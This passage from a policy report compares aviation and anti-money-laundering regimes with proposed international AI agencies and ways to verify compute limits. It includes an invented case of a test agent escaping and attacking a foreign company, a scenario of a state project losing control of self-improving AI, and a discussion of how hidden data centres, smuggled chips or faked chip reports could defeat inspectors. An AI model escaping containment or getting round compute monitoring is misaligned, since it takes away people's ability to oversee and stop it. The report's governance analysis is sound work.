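The American rating applies to a whole country. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones, and American airlines could not sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. Mexico regained the top rating in September 2023. The European Union instead publishes a list of airlines that it bans from its airports.

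These penalties work because an aircraft has to land somewhere, and the government that controls the airport can refuse it. Their effect also depends on the size of that country's market. The United States has the largest, so its rating matters a great deal to foreign airlines. A small country that closed its airports to an unsafe foreign airline might mostly hurt its own travellers.

Robert Trager and other researchers want to adapt this arrangement for AI, with countries restricting trade with states that fail an international review. But countries would have less control over AI companies than over airlines, which need permission to land. A government could keep a foreign company's AI products out of its market, but the company could still train a dangerous model at home, and people could still download an open-weight one.

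### The Boeing 737 MAX

The arrangement also assumes that the country that certifies an aircraft does so competently, because other states usually rely on that certificate instead of repeating all the tests. The United States and the European Union, for example, have agreed that their safety rules are compatible enough for each to accept many of the other's findings.

This trust was misplaced with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017, and two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software received false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing had not made clear to key FAA officials how powerful the software had become.

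An ICAO audit was unlikely to catch this, because auditors examine how a regulator works and do not test each aircraft it approves. ICAO could not ground the aircraft after the crashes either, since that power belongs to individual states. China grounded it on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, the European Union followed on 12 March, and the United States waited until 13 March.

An AI regulator could easily repeat the FAA's mistake, because governments short of skilled staff will be tempted to let developers test their own models. An international body that checked only whether the regulator had a proper procedure might still give a country that did this its top rating. The 737 MAX gives some reason for optimism, because foreign regulators acted against an American aircraft before the FAA did. But they could do so only because the aircraft was already flying in their airspace,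 and foreign regulators might have nothing to ban if a developer lost control of a model before releasing it.

### How much of aviation's safety record belongs to ICAO

Flying has become very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. ICAO counted 85 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2025, 4 of them fatal, or 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because one accident killed 260 people.

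The airlines' trade association, IATA, counts accidents differently and lists 51 for 2025, 8 of them fatal, with 394 deaths on board (IATA, 2026). Fatal accidents are so rare that a change in definition can double the count, and one year's figures are weak evidence of whether safety is improving.

ICAO's claim to some of the credit rests mainly on a chart comparing the actual number of fatal accidents with the number there would have been if the lowest rate of 1975–99 had continued as traffic grew. The actual number is far lower in recent years. ICAO attributes the difference to its audits together with better technology, growing concern about safety and other oversight measures, and does not try to separate their effects.

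The chart exaggerates what the audits might have achieved, since it assumes that safety would have stopped improving in 1999. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that the risk per boarding had already fallen almost fourfold between 1968–77 and 1988–97, before the audits could have had much effect, and that it fell about sixfold over the next two decades. The faster fall is consistent with the audits having helped, but manufacturers were also improving warning systems and engines over the same period.

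Airlines have other reasons to be careful. Insurers can charge a risky airline more or refuse to cover it, and IATA runs its own safety audits. InTravel Report (2026) cites IATA figures of 0.98 accidents per million flights for airlines on IATA's audit registry and 2.55 for the rest. The difference doesn't prove that IATA's audits work either, because well-run airlines may be more likely to join the registry. A better test of ICAO's audits would compare accident rates in countries whose audit scores rose with those in similar countries whose scores did not.

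ICAO's common standards are probably its least disputable contribution. A collision warning system works far better if every aircraft nearby carries compatible equipment, and no single manufacturer or insurer could have arranged that. For AI, the nearest equivalents might be a shared format for incident reports or a shared way of testing models, neither of which would need an inspectorate.

### How FATF works without a treaty

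G7 leaders, worried about drug money passing through banks, created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. They did this by declaration, which no parliament had to ratify. The following year, FATF published 40 recommendations for governments, such as making banks check who their customers are and report suspicious payments.

FATF's recommendations have no legal force. Even so, FATF has spread them to about 200 economies, according to a piece in Microsoft's collection by Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book on FATF's lists.

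Officials from other countries carry out the evaluations. They come from finance ministries, central banks and sometimes the police, so they tend to know the subject from their own work. They read the country's laws, visit it, and question officials and bankers. Since 2013 they have given each country separate marks for whether it has the right rules and whether those rules produce results, such as convictions and confiscated money.

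FATF publicly names the countries with the most serious weaknesses three times a year. A country on the "grey list" has agreed to a plan to correct its failings by set deadlines. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, such as North Korea, and FATF calls on governments to protect their financial systems from the countries on it.

Banks impose most of the penalty on countries that FATF lists. They generally charge customers from those countries more and take longer over their payments, because they fear handling illegal money. An honest importer may lose business as a result, which gives it a reason to press its government for reform. FATF therefore needs no sanctions budget or UN Security Council vote to put pressure on a government.

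### Whether listing changes behaviour

Morse considers this pressure "extremely effective" at getting countries to improve their compliance. Her earlier research found that listing made governments more likely to pass laws against terrorist financing. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its national income. This effect is hard to estimate because investors often already have other reasons to leave when a country joins the list.

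Pakistan was on the FATF grey list from 2018 to 2022. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States blame him for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and his earlier detentions had not lasted. The timing suggests that the listing influenced the conviction, though Pakistan was also under direct pressure from the United States.

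Critics say that many countries comply mainly on paper, and FATF's own figures support them. In 2022 it reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, though results were much weaker. About half had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% did so effectively.

FATF started giving separate marks for results partly to deal with this problem. ICAO has similarly trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether a procedure that exists on paper is used in practice. A body that checked AI regulators would need to make the same distinction from the start, because a government could pass a model law on AI testing within months and then employ nobody able to carry out a test.

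The pressure from banks also has side effects. Some banks stop serving whole groups of customers, including charities in poor countries, because checking each customer costs more than the bank earns from them. Governments have used rules against terrorist financing to harass organisations they dislike. FATF began studying these effects in 2021, more than thirty years after it was founded.

### Whether aviation or finance is a good model for AI

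Wagman (2026), who once chaired FATF's risk group, prefers finance to nuclear arms control as a model for governing AI in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. Competing private companies build AI and sell it across borders, as banks sell financial services. Wagman concedes that FATF is "far from perfect", but argues that it changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty-making.

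The analogy is weaker for the worst AI disasters. FATF can be worth having even if a great deal of dirty money still gets through, because each laundered dollar does limited harm. ICAO can also be useful with an average score of 69%. But average compliance is a poor measure of safety when the risk depends on the least compliant countries. If 190 countries controlled their AI developers perfectly and three did not, average compliance would be very high, but the danger might be almost unchanged.

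Aviation also had a long record of accidents. Investigators could recover the wreckage, find out which part or procedure had failed, and change the standard for every later aircraft. ICAO still bases its priorities on past accidents, concentrating on the kinds that have killed the most people. Everyone also roughly agrees that a safe aircraft carries people to their destination without hurting anyone. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and a general-purpose model has so many uses that no short definition of safe behaviour covers them all.

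The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are the start of a record of smaller AI failures. Regulators can learn from such failures without waiting for a catastrophe, as aviation regulators learn from near misses as well as crashes. But they can only learn from failures that somebody notices and reports.

Supporters of the FATF model reply that rules can come before long experience. In late October 2001, about seven weeks after the 11 September attacks, FATF adopted eight recommendations on terrorist financing at a special meeting in Washington. Governments did not have to agree on a definition of terrorism first. Morse points out that UN members had been negotiating a comprehensive terrorism convention for more than 20 years without success, while the Security Council had told states in 2001 to pass laws on terrorism without defining it. Governments could similarly require companies to screen DNA orders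 or report escaped AI agents without settling what "safe AI" means.

FATF's quick action in 2001 is a persuasive answer to the claim that international rules always take decades. But FATF could act quickly because it already existed, had a small membership and knew how banks could trace money. It also acted after thousands of people had died. The example is therefore a better argument for setting up a modest AI body early than for expecting governments to create one in a crisis. Applying the rules also took much longer than writing them, and Pakistan was still correcting its failures two decades later.

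## Designs for an international AI agency, risk by risk

Proposals for an AI agency borrow from institutions in atomic energy, aviation and finance, but some would also have the agency build AI models itself. In 2023, Ho and colleagues sorted the possible jobs of such an agency into four groups, and most of the detailed designs combine two or more.

### Four jobs an agency could do

- Scientific assessment: A commission of experts would try to agree on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. The UN's scientific panel already does part of this work.
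- Standards and monitoring: An organisation would write safety standards, help states to apply them and perhaps check that they do.
- Shared access: A partnership would buy or build advanced AI for countries that could not otherwise afford it, much as Gavi does with vaccines.
- Joint safety research: A large laboratory, similar to the CERN physics centre near Geneva, would study how to make AI reliable and harder to misuse.

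Ho and colleagues see problems with all four. A commission on advanced AI would have far less research to assess than a recent climate assessment, which drew on 14,000 scientific papers. A partnership that shared powerful general-purpose models could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. A joint laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need safety work, and those companies might refuse to share their models for fear that outsiders would copy them.

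Standard-setters would have to keep up with a fast-moving technology and persuade states to take part. Sharing access to models or computing power could help persuade them, because a country might accept monitoring in return.

### Inspecting the places where companies train models

Belfield wants an International AI Agency to grow out of the national institutes that test frontier models. The institutes would first run their own tests and form a network. Governments would then agree on common protections at AI summits, and the agency would monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the benefits of the technology.

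The penalty would come from a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Every advanced chip would have an identity number and an entry in a registry, and auditors would check a random sample. A state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Chip-exporting countries could apply this penalty without a UN Security Council vote, but it would have little effect on a state that made its own chips or had already stockpiled enough.

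*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which relies on a network of national institutes instead of a central agency. The institutes would set a compute threshold, and a developer could continue work on a model above it only while the institutes were satisfied that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. The institutes would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute those customers used. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models and would need both the United States and China as members.

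Each member state would be responsible for pausing a dangerous project on its own territory. Other members would often have to trust its judgement, because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Foreign aviation regulators relied in a similar way on the US certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which then crashed twice. The tests are also a weak basis for a ruling, since the UK's AISI has said that they cannot certify a system as safe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that inspectors have no way to measure what an AI system can do that is equivalent to counting centrifuges.

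### A treaty to halt work towards superintelligence

The strictest of these designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit group. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. Their draft treaty sets three levels for new models:

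- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train models without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would ban training, apart from specific exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

The ban would start at a hundredth of the compute threshold in California's law. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about four times as much compute as the ban would allow.

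Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 10^22 in four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is a serious drawback, but without it the compute limits would steadily become less effective.

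An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. Other countries would have to obey the treaty's limits but could join the council's discussions only by invitation. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without the two leading powers and that the council could expand. Their design may be realistic, but it would give other countries less say than they have at the IAEA.

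The penalties would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project approaching superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty, and they propose reaching it in stages, starting with confidence-building measures.

They also accept that a government could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers. They think the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away or impossible, the treaty would create new surveillance powers when there was no imminent danger to prevent.

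Inspection designs also share a practical weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools international proposals depend on, such as chips that measure their own workload, are not yet reliable enough for governments to use.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification, a plan meant to avoid much of this intrusion. An international organisation would judge whether each state regulated its AI companies properly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* explains that a certified state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. It would also license companies to train models above a compute threshold, and cloud providers could refuse to serve anyone without a licence.

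In a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but thinks governments could set up a standards body within months. Like FATF, it could begin with a declaration at a summit. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. The body would update these rules quickly after new incidents.

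Members could refuse to import AI products that depend on countries that regulate AI badly. They could also withhold what those countries need to build AI, such as the Netherlands' chip-making machines and South Korea's memory chips. Trager expects China and the United States to join, especially if their trading partners do.

Trager argues that the body could easily check whether states had adopted its standards, because laws are public. This would verify only the wording of the laws, and the records of ICAO and FATF show that states improve their laws much faster than their enforcement. Trager would also use data from cloud companies and information that developers agree to share directly. These could show whether companies were following the rules, if the companies reported honestly.

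The trade penalties could also be unfair to poorer countries. A state with no frontier developer might lose access to chips and models because it could not afford enough regulators. A certification body could reduce this problem by paying to train regulators and by applying most of its requirements only to states where companies build or host powerful models. Otherwise, excluded governments may prefer an organisation with fewer requirements. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a 2026 paper, describes a body proposed by China that states could join without subscribing to any political model.

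### One laboratory for the most advanced models

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more radical answer in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in which countries would develop the most advanced AI together. In a related plan by Miotti and Akash Wasil, only MAGIC could train models above 10^24 FLOP. Companies would no longer compete to build such models, and fewer sites would need protection against theft.

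A joint laboratory does not need a monopoly. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter from 2023, combined a "CERN for AI Safety" with limits on everyone's training and a commission to monitor compliance. Belfield suggests a project run by the United States, its allies and private companies, followed in the last stage by agreements with adversaries. China would probably regard such a project as an attempt to win the race, at least until it had its own agreement.

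The main objection to MAGIC is that it could concentrate power in a way that governments should fear. Whoever controlled the consortium would control the world's best AI, with no rival able to match it. Its members could divide control among several countries and require many of them to approve any use of a new model. These rules would help only if members could enforce them against the consortium's own staff, who would understand the systems far better than visiting diplomats would. A security failure would also expose the world's most dangerous models.

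The Conditional AI Safety Treaty does not exempt an international laboratory, so outside institutes could pause the laboratory's work. This check would be useful even to governments that favour a joint project.

### Plans from company leaders and scientists in 2026

Three company leaders published their own plans in June and July 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes Dario Amodei's proposal for a US regulator modelled on the FAA. Outside testers would have to examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, bioweapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The regulator could block a release and fine a company a share of its revenue.

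Demis Hassabis modeled his proposal on FINRA, the body through which the American brokerage industry pays for and runs much of its own supervision. Tech Policy Press treats the proposal as part of an American system, while 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* calls it an international standards body and says that Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Altman himself proposes an international forum led by the United States. American leadership might help it start quickly, but would give China an obvious reason to stay out.

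An industry-funded body could pay enough to attract people who understand frontier models, but its income and much of its expertise would come from the companies it supervised. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists capture by industry among the risks any AI institution would have to consider. Governments could reduce this risk by collecting compulsory fees, appointing most of the board and barring examiners from taking jobs at the companies for some years after they leave.

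In an open letter on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with a narrower remit, setting containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would also keep a registry of significant incidents and eventually make it public. Developers would at first keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight.

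The letter calls some of the 2026 incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, also blames engineering failures, so this proposal may be one of the easier ones to agree on.

The table compares the main international designs.

| Design | Members | Main powers | What triggers action | Penalty |
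|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | States that want advanced chips | Certify national rules, later inspect data centres | A frontier training run | No imports of advanced chips |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Must include the US and China | National institutes test models and can require a pause | A compute threshold set by the institutes | Each state enforces the pause at home |
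| MIRI's draft treaty | Led by the US and China, open to all | Approve, pause or ban training; inspect chips | 10^22 FLOP for approval, 10^24 for a ban | Sanctions, then disruption |
| Trager's standards body | States that join by declaration | Certify governments | A state falls short of the standards | Limits on trade in AI and chips |
| MAGIC | Countries in the consortium | Build the most advanced models | 10^24 FLOP in one version | Depends on a ban on rival projects |
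| The scientists' letter | For governments to decide | Set containment standards, record incidents | A cyber-capable model or a significant incident | Left to a later, more formal system |

Three invented cases show how differently these designs would work in practice.

### An open-weight model that helps people make a weapon

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in January, and in March researchers discover that the model greatly helps novices produce a dangerous virus. By then, people in many countries have copies of the weights.

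Under Belfield's plan, independent experts could have tested the model before January, and a regulator might have blocked its release. That would depend on the model's size, because the plan's threshold rises over time to cover only the largest systems. As compute needs fall, a dangerous model could be too small for the rules to cover.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty handles this better in principle, because the national institutes could lower the threshold or add other tests of risk. But a lower threshold would give them more models to examine. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and few institutes could examine that many in depth.

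MIRI's treaty would prevent the company from training such a model if the training needed more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that stopping the use of already published models is not feasible, and would instead ban further training of those models above 10^23 FLOP. This would prevent large improvements, but removing a model's refusals would probably take far less compute.

The body Trager proposes would put pressure on the company's government. The threat of losing chips might persuade that government to ban such releases in advance, but a penalty in March would not remove any existing copies. MAGIC could keep its own weights secret as long as its security held, but it would not protect against a smaller model released by someone else.

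All these designs are therefore mostly useful before a model's weights are published. But blocking a release prevents outside researchers from studying the model, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access can make AI less safe. Once the weights are public, a government would get more help from DNA suppliers that screen orders and from stocks of medicine. A standards body could require its members to make all their DNA suppliers screen orders.

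### An escaped agent that attacks a foreign company

Suppose a developer is testing an agent in one country, and the agent escapes and breaks into a company's systems in another. The developer notices five days later.

The scientists' proposal fits this case best. Physical disconnection would probably have kept the agent inside, although testers would first have had to copy in every tool it needed. If it had still got out, the registry could have warned other developers about the flaw. To help the victim, governments would also have to agree on a duty to notify. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a paper from November 2026, cites the nuclear conventions on early notification and emergency assistance, which states adopted within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Governments could adopt a similar convention for AI.

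Designs based on monitoring training would help much less. A cloud company's usage report might show that thousands of chips were busy, but not that an agent was using them to attack someone. MIRI's inspectors would try to distinguish training new models from running old ones, but the attack could look like ordinary, permitted use. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would add tests during development, which could give agents more chances to escape unless its security audits covered the test environments.

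The international body Trager proposes would check whether the developer's country required companies to contain their agents and report incidents. After the attack, it could tighten the standard within weeks, as FATF did in 2001. It would not investigate the break-in or compensate the victim.

MAGIC would reduce the number of places from which a very advanced agent could escape. But a company that suffered an attack from MAGIC's laboratory might find it hard to sue, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. The treaty creating the consortium would need to specify who pays for the damage.

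### A state project close to automating AI research

In the hardest case, a government runs a secret project in its own data centres, where AI systems do most of the designing of their successors. If the process speeds up, the project could get far ahead of its rivals before anyone outside knew, and its own staff might lose control of it.

Trager's standards would allow such work only under strict supervision, but the body would learn little about a secret state project from public laws or commercial cloud companies. Withholding chips would slow a country that still needed to import them, but the chips already in its data centres would keep working. Belfield's registry could reveal that many chips had gone missing, though it would be less useful if the government had bought them before the registry started.

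The Conditional AI Safety Treaty covers military projects, but it would leave each government to pause its own. A government that believed it was months from a decisive lead would be very unlikely to do that. The treaty's supporters suggest that international inspectors might reduce suspicion between states, and they seem essential for military projects.

MIRI wrote its treaty to prevent this situation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. A global agreement would give researchers more time, but it has two serious weaknesses here.

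The treaty's council must approve surprise inspections and decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own site. The other country could still gather evidence with satellites and spies, which the treaty permits. But trying to disrupt a nuclear-armed state's most valuable project could start a war.

The other weakness is timing. The treaty mainly controls training, but Scher and colleagues say that once a system could automate much of its own development, governments would also have to control how people run AI. Inspectors would then need to know what millions of running copies were doing. A treaty adopted after that point would have to be more intrusive than this one.

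MAGIC would bring this research under joint control if the leading powers joined and gave up their national projects. Each power would still have to make sure the others had not kept a secret project. The consortium would also have to decide whether to automate its own research, but competition would no longer be an excuse to rush.

Governments could at least agree in advance on when to stop. In 2024, scientists from China and Western countries proposed an international body that would bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states adopted "model registration, disclosure and tripwires", according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A tripwire might be an AI system completing a month's research without human help. Any project that reached this point would have to stop and report it. Governments would then not have to argue about the danger during a crisis,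 but a secret project could choose not to report.

### One agency or several

The three cases require different members and powers. Every country with a computer network has an interest in hearing about escaped agents. Controls on automated research depend mainly on the few states that could carry it out. DNA screening has to cover every supplier, including those in countries with no AI industry.

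This is a good argument for several bodies. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick envisioned a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions, instead of a single agency. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view about research in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They found at a workshop of experts that no single institution or process can lead on it. With several bodies, a dispute over inspections need not stop scientists from publishing an assessment or governments from calling each other in an emergency. It would also be harder for one company or great power to capture the whole system.

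Small groups can also start sooner. Ho and colleagues suggest that the leading AI states may have to deal with urgent risks first, though they warn that other countries may be harder to recruit later. Governments that had no part in writing the rules may see no reason to follow them.

Several bodies would cost more to run than one, and poorer countries would struggle to send qualified people to all of them. States might also choose whichever body had the weakest rules. Some dangers could also fall outside every body's remit. If an agent escaped from a military laboratory, a registry for companies might have no right to the details, and a treaty on training might not cover what the agent did after training. Governments that set up separate bodies would have to decide beforehand which one takes charge of such a case.

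## Whether an agency could check compliance

A government that limited its own AI projects while a rival secretly ignored the same limit would fall behind and gain little safety. States will therefore want verification, a way to check that others are complying, before they accept limits on training. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, but few are both ready to use and reliable enough for rivals to depend on, and the best of those need inspectors on site.

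### Correct and complete declarations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from the IAEA. Companies and governments would declare which large groups of AI chips they own and how they use them. Inspectors would then check that the declarations are correct and complete. Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed why completeness matters.

To check correctness, inspectors have to catch both lies and honest reports of forbidden work. A company may say that its chips spent March training a weather model when they were training a general-purpose one. Or the report may be true, but the training data may have included banned information about viruses. To check completeness, inspectors have to rule out both unreported work on the chips they know about and undeclared data centres.

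Baker and colleagues point out that a state that cheats will choose whichever of these four routes carries the least risk of discovery. Excellent checks on declared sites are therefore of little use if a state can easily hide an undeclared one.

### Six layers of checks

The framework has six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four routes:

- Security features in chips: The chip records what it runs and signs the record with a secret key.
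- Network taps: Devices on the cables between chips intercept the data they exchange, and inspectors compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors: Power meters and similar instruments show roughly how much computing took place, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work to see if they get the same result.
- Whistleblower programmes: Employees can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward.
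- Interviews: Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions.
- National intelligence: Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking.

The layers that rely on people could start soon. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Using several layers helps if they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each missed half of all violations, only one violation in eight would escape all three. But a state that frightened its engineers into silence could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

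Developers also fear that inspectors would steal their models. Some chips have a feature called confidential computing, which can run a test that both sides have approved and release only the result. The UK's AISI has used it to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined. But the pilot involved willing partners, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined hackers could break current versions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the feature does not yet cover work spread across many chips, such as frontier training.

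Even accurate instruments leave a margin of error. A declared data centre with 20,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would provide 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors could account for 42 million, the remaining 1.2 million would be enough for about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This gap of less than 3% would hardly matter under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but it could hide a violation of the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

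### When inspectors can replace technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed. Chips that reported their own location would make some of these visits unnecessary, but engineers would first have to stop owners from extracting a chip's secret key and using it to fake the reports.

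Inspectors could also limit what known chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections between them and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would not have to see any code. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, so the outside connections might have to be made slower over time.

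Relying on inspectors instead of technology makes an agreement harder to accept, because foreign officials would spend long periods beside a country's most valuable computers. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). But those inspectors work for the American regulator, and a Chinese inspector in a California data centre would meet much more resistance.

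### How ready each method is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, rates how ready 20 methods are. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published research, so secret work may be further along. The table combines the ratings with findings from the other papers.

| Method | What it could detect | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New or resold chips that go missing | Proposed; needs engineering but no new science |
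| Chips that report their location | Chips moved to another country | Software version nearly ready; tamper-resistant version needs research |
| Meters inside chips | Training above a limit | Proposed; no working prototype |
| Network taps | Work that differs from the declaration | Proposed |
| Reruns of declared training | False training records | Early research |
| Software that recognises training | Training disguised as other work | 95% accurate in tests, but not tested against cheats |
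| Data-centre inspection | Missing or extra chips at known sites | Ready, if states allow access |
| Power records | Large, steady electricity use | Available, but error rate for spotting AI unknown |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use; weak for small sites |
| Whistleblower rewards and interviews | Anything an insider knows about | In use in other fields |

Location reports rely on the speed of light. If a chip answers a trusted server within a thousandth of a second, it cannot be more than about 150 km away. By one estimate, setting up and running such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

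Meters inside chips are much further off. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop them, and it would take another 4 years for enough data centres to have the new chips. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart hoped for a quicker solution, a secure processor added beside existing chips. Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, but by April 2026 nobody had publicly built such a processor.

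The US financial regulator's whistleblower program is a good model. It pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher adds that offering asylum to an informant's whole family might encourage people in a secret government project to come forward. Formal powers can still go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which that state cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

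### How hard it is to hide a data centre

A large training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 160,000 chips to finish in 90 days. This assumes each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves at 40% of its maximum speed. At that rate the run takes 1.25 trillion chip-seconds, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. Running 160,000 H100s would use about 160 megawatts (MW).

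A large data centre would be hard to hide, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Satellites can usually find one with 10,000 H100 chips, which uses about 10 MW, because it has large cooling equipment on an unusually small building. Smaller ones are harder to spot, since a data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

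The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that disguised its cooling or built underground would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

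Sales records can help where satellites fail. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to around a million. That would still be six times as many as the example needs, though the chips are unlikely to all be in one place.

New chips are easier to track because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips sold before tracking began, and the number of those grows each year they wait.

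Smugglers could still divert some chips in transit. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months (*The Open-Weight Paradox*). That sum would have bought about 5,000 H100s at that year's price.

### Why fixed thresholds stop working

Better training methods reduce the number of chips a secret project would need. MIRI's draft treaty assumes the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, and the table also shows a faster, sixfold rate.

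| | Today | In two years, at threefold a year | In two years, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips needed for 90 days | 160,000 | 18,000 | 4,500 |
| Approximate power | 160 MW | 18 MW | 4.5 MW |

At the slower rate, satellites might still find the site in two years. At the faster rate, they probably would not, and the smuggling network would have supplied enough chips. A project that trains for longer needs even fewer chips. Spreading today's run over a year instead of 90 days would cut the number from 160,000 to about 40,000.

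The law would also stop covering an equally capable model as the compute needed to train it fell. That compute would drop below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 11 to 18 months and below the EU's 10^25 in roughly two to three and a half years. Efficiency could also improve faster than some inspection technology can be installed. If secure meters took six years to reach most data centres and efficiency tripled every year, the model in the example would by then need only about 220 chips. The meters could still monitor the larger models of that time, but they could not prevent a small group from matching today's.

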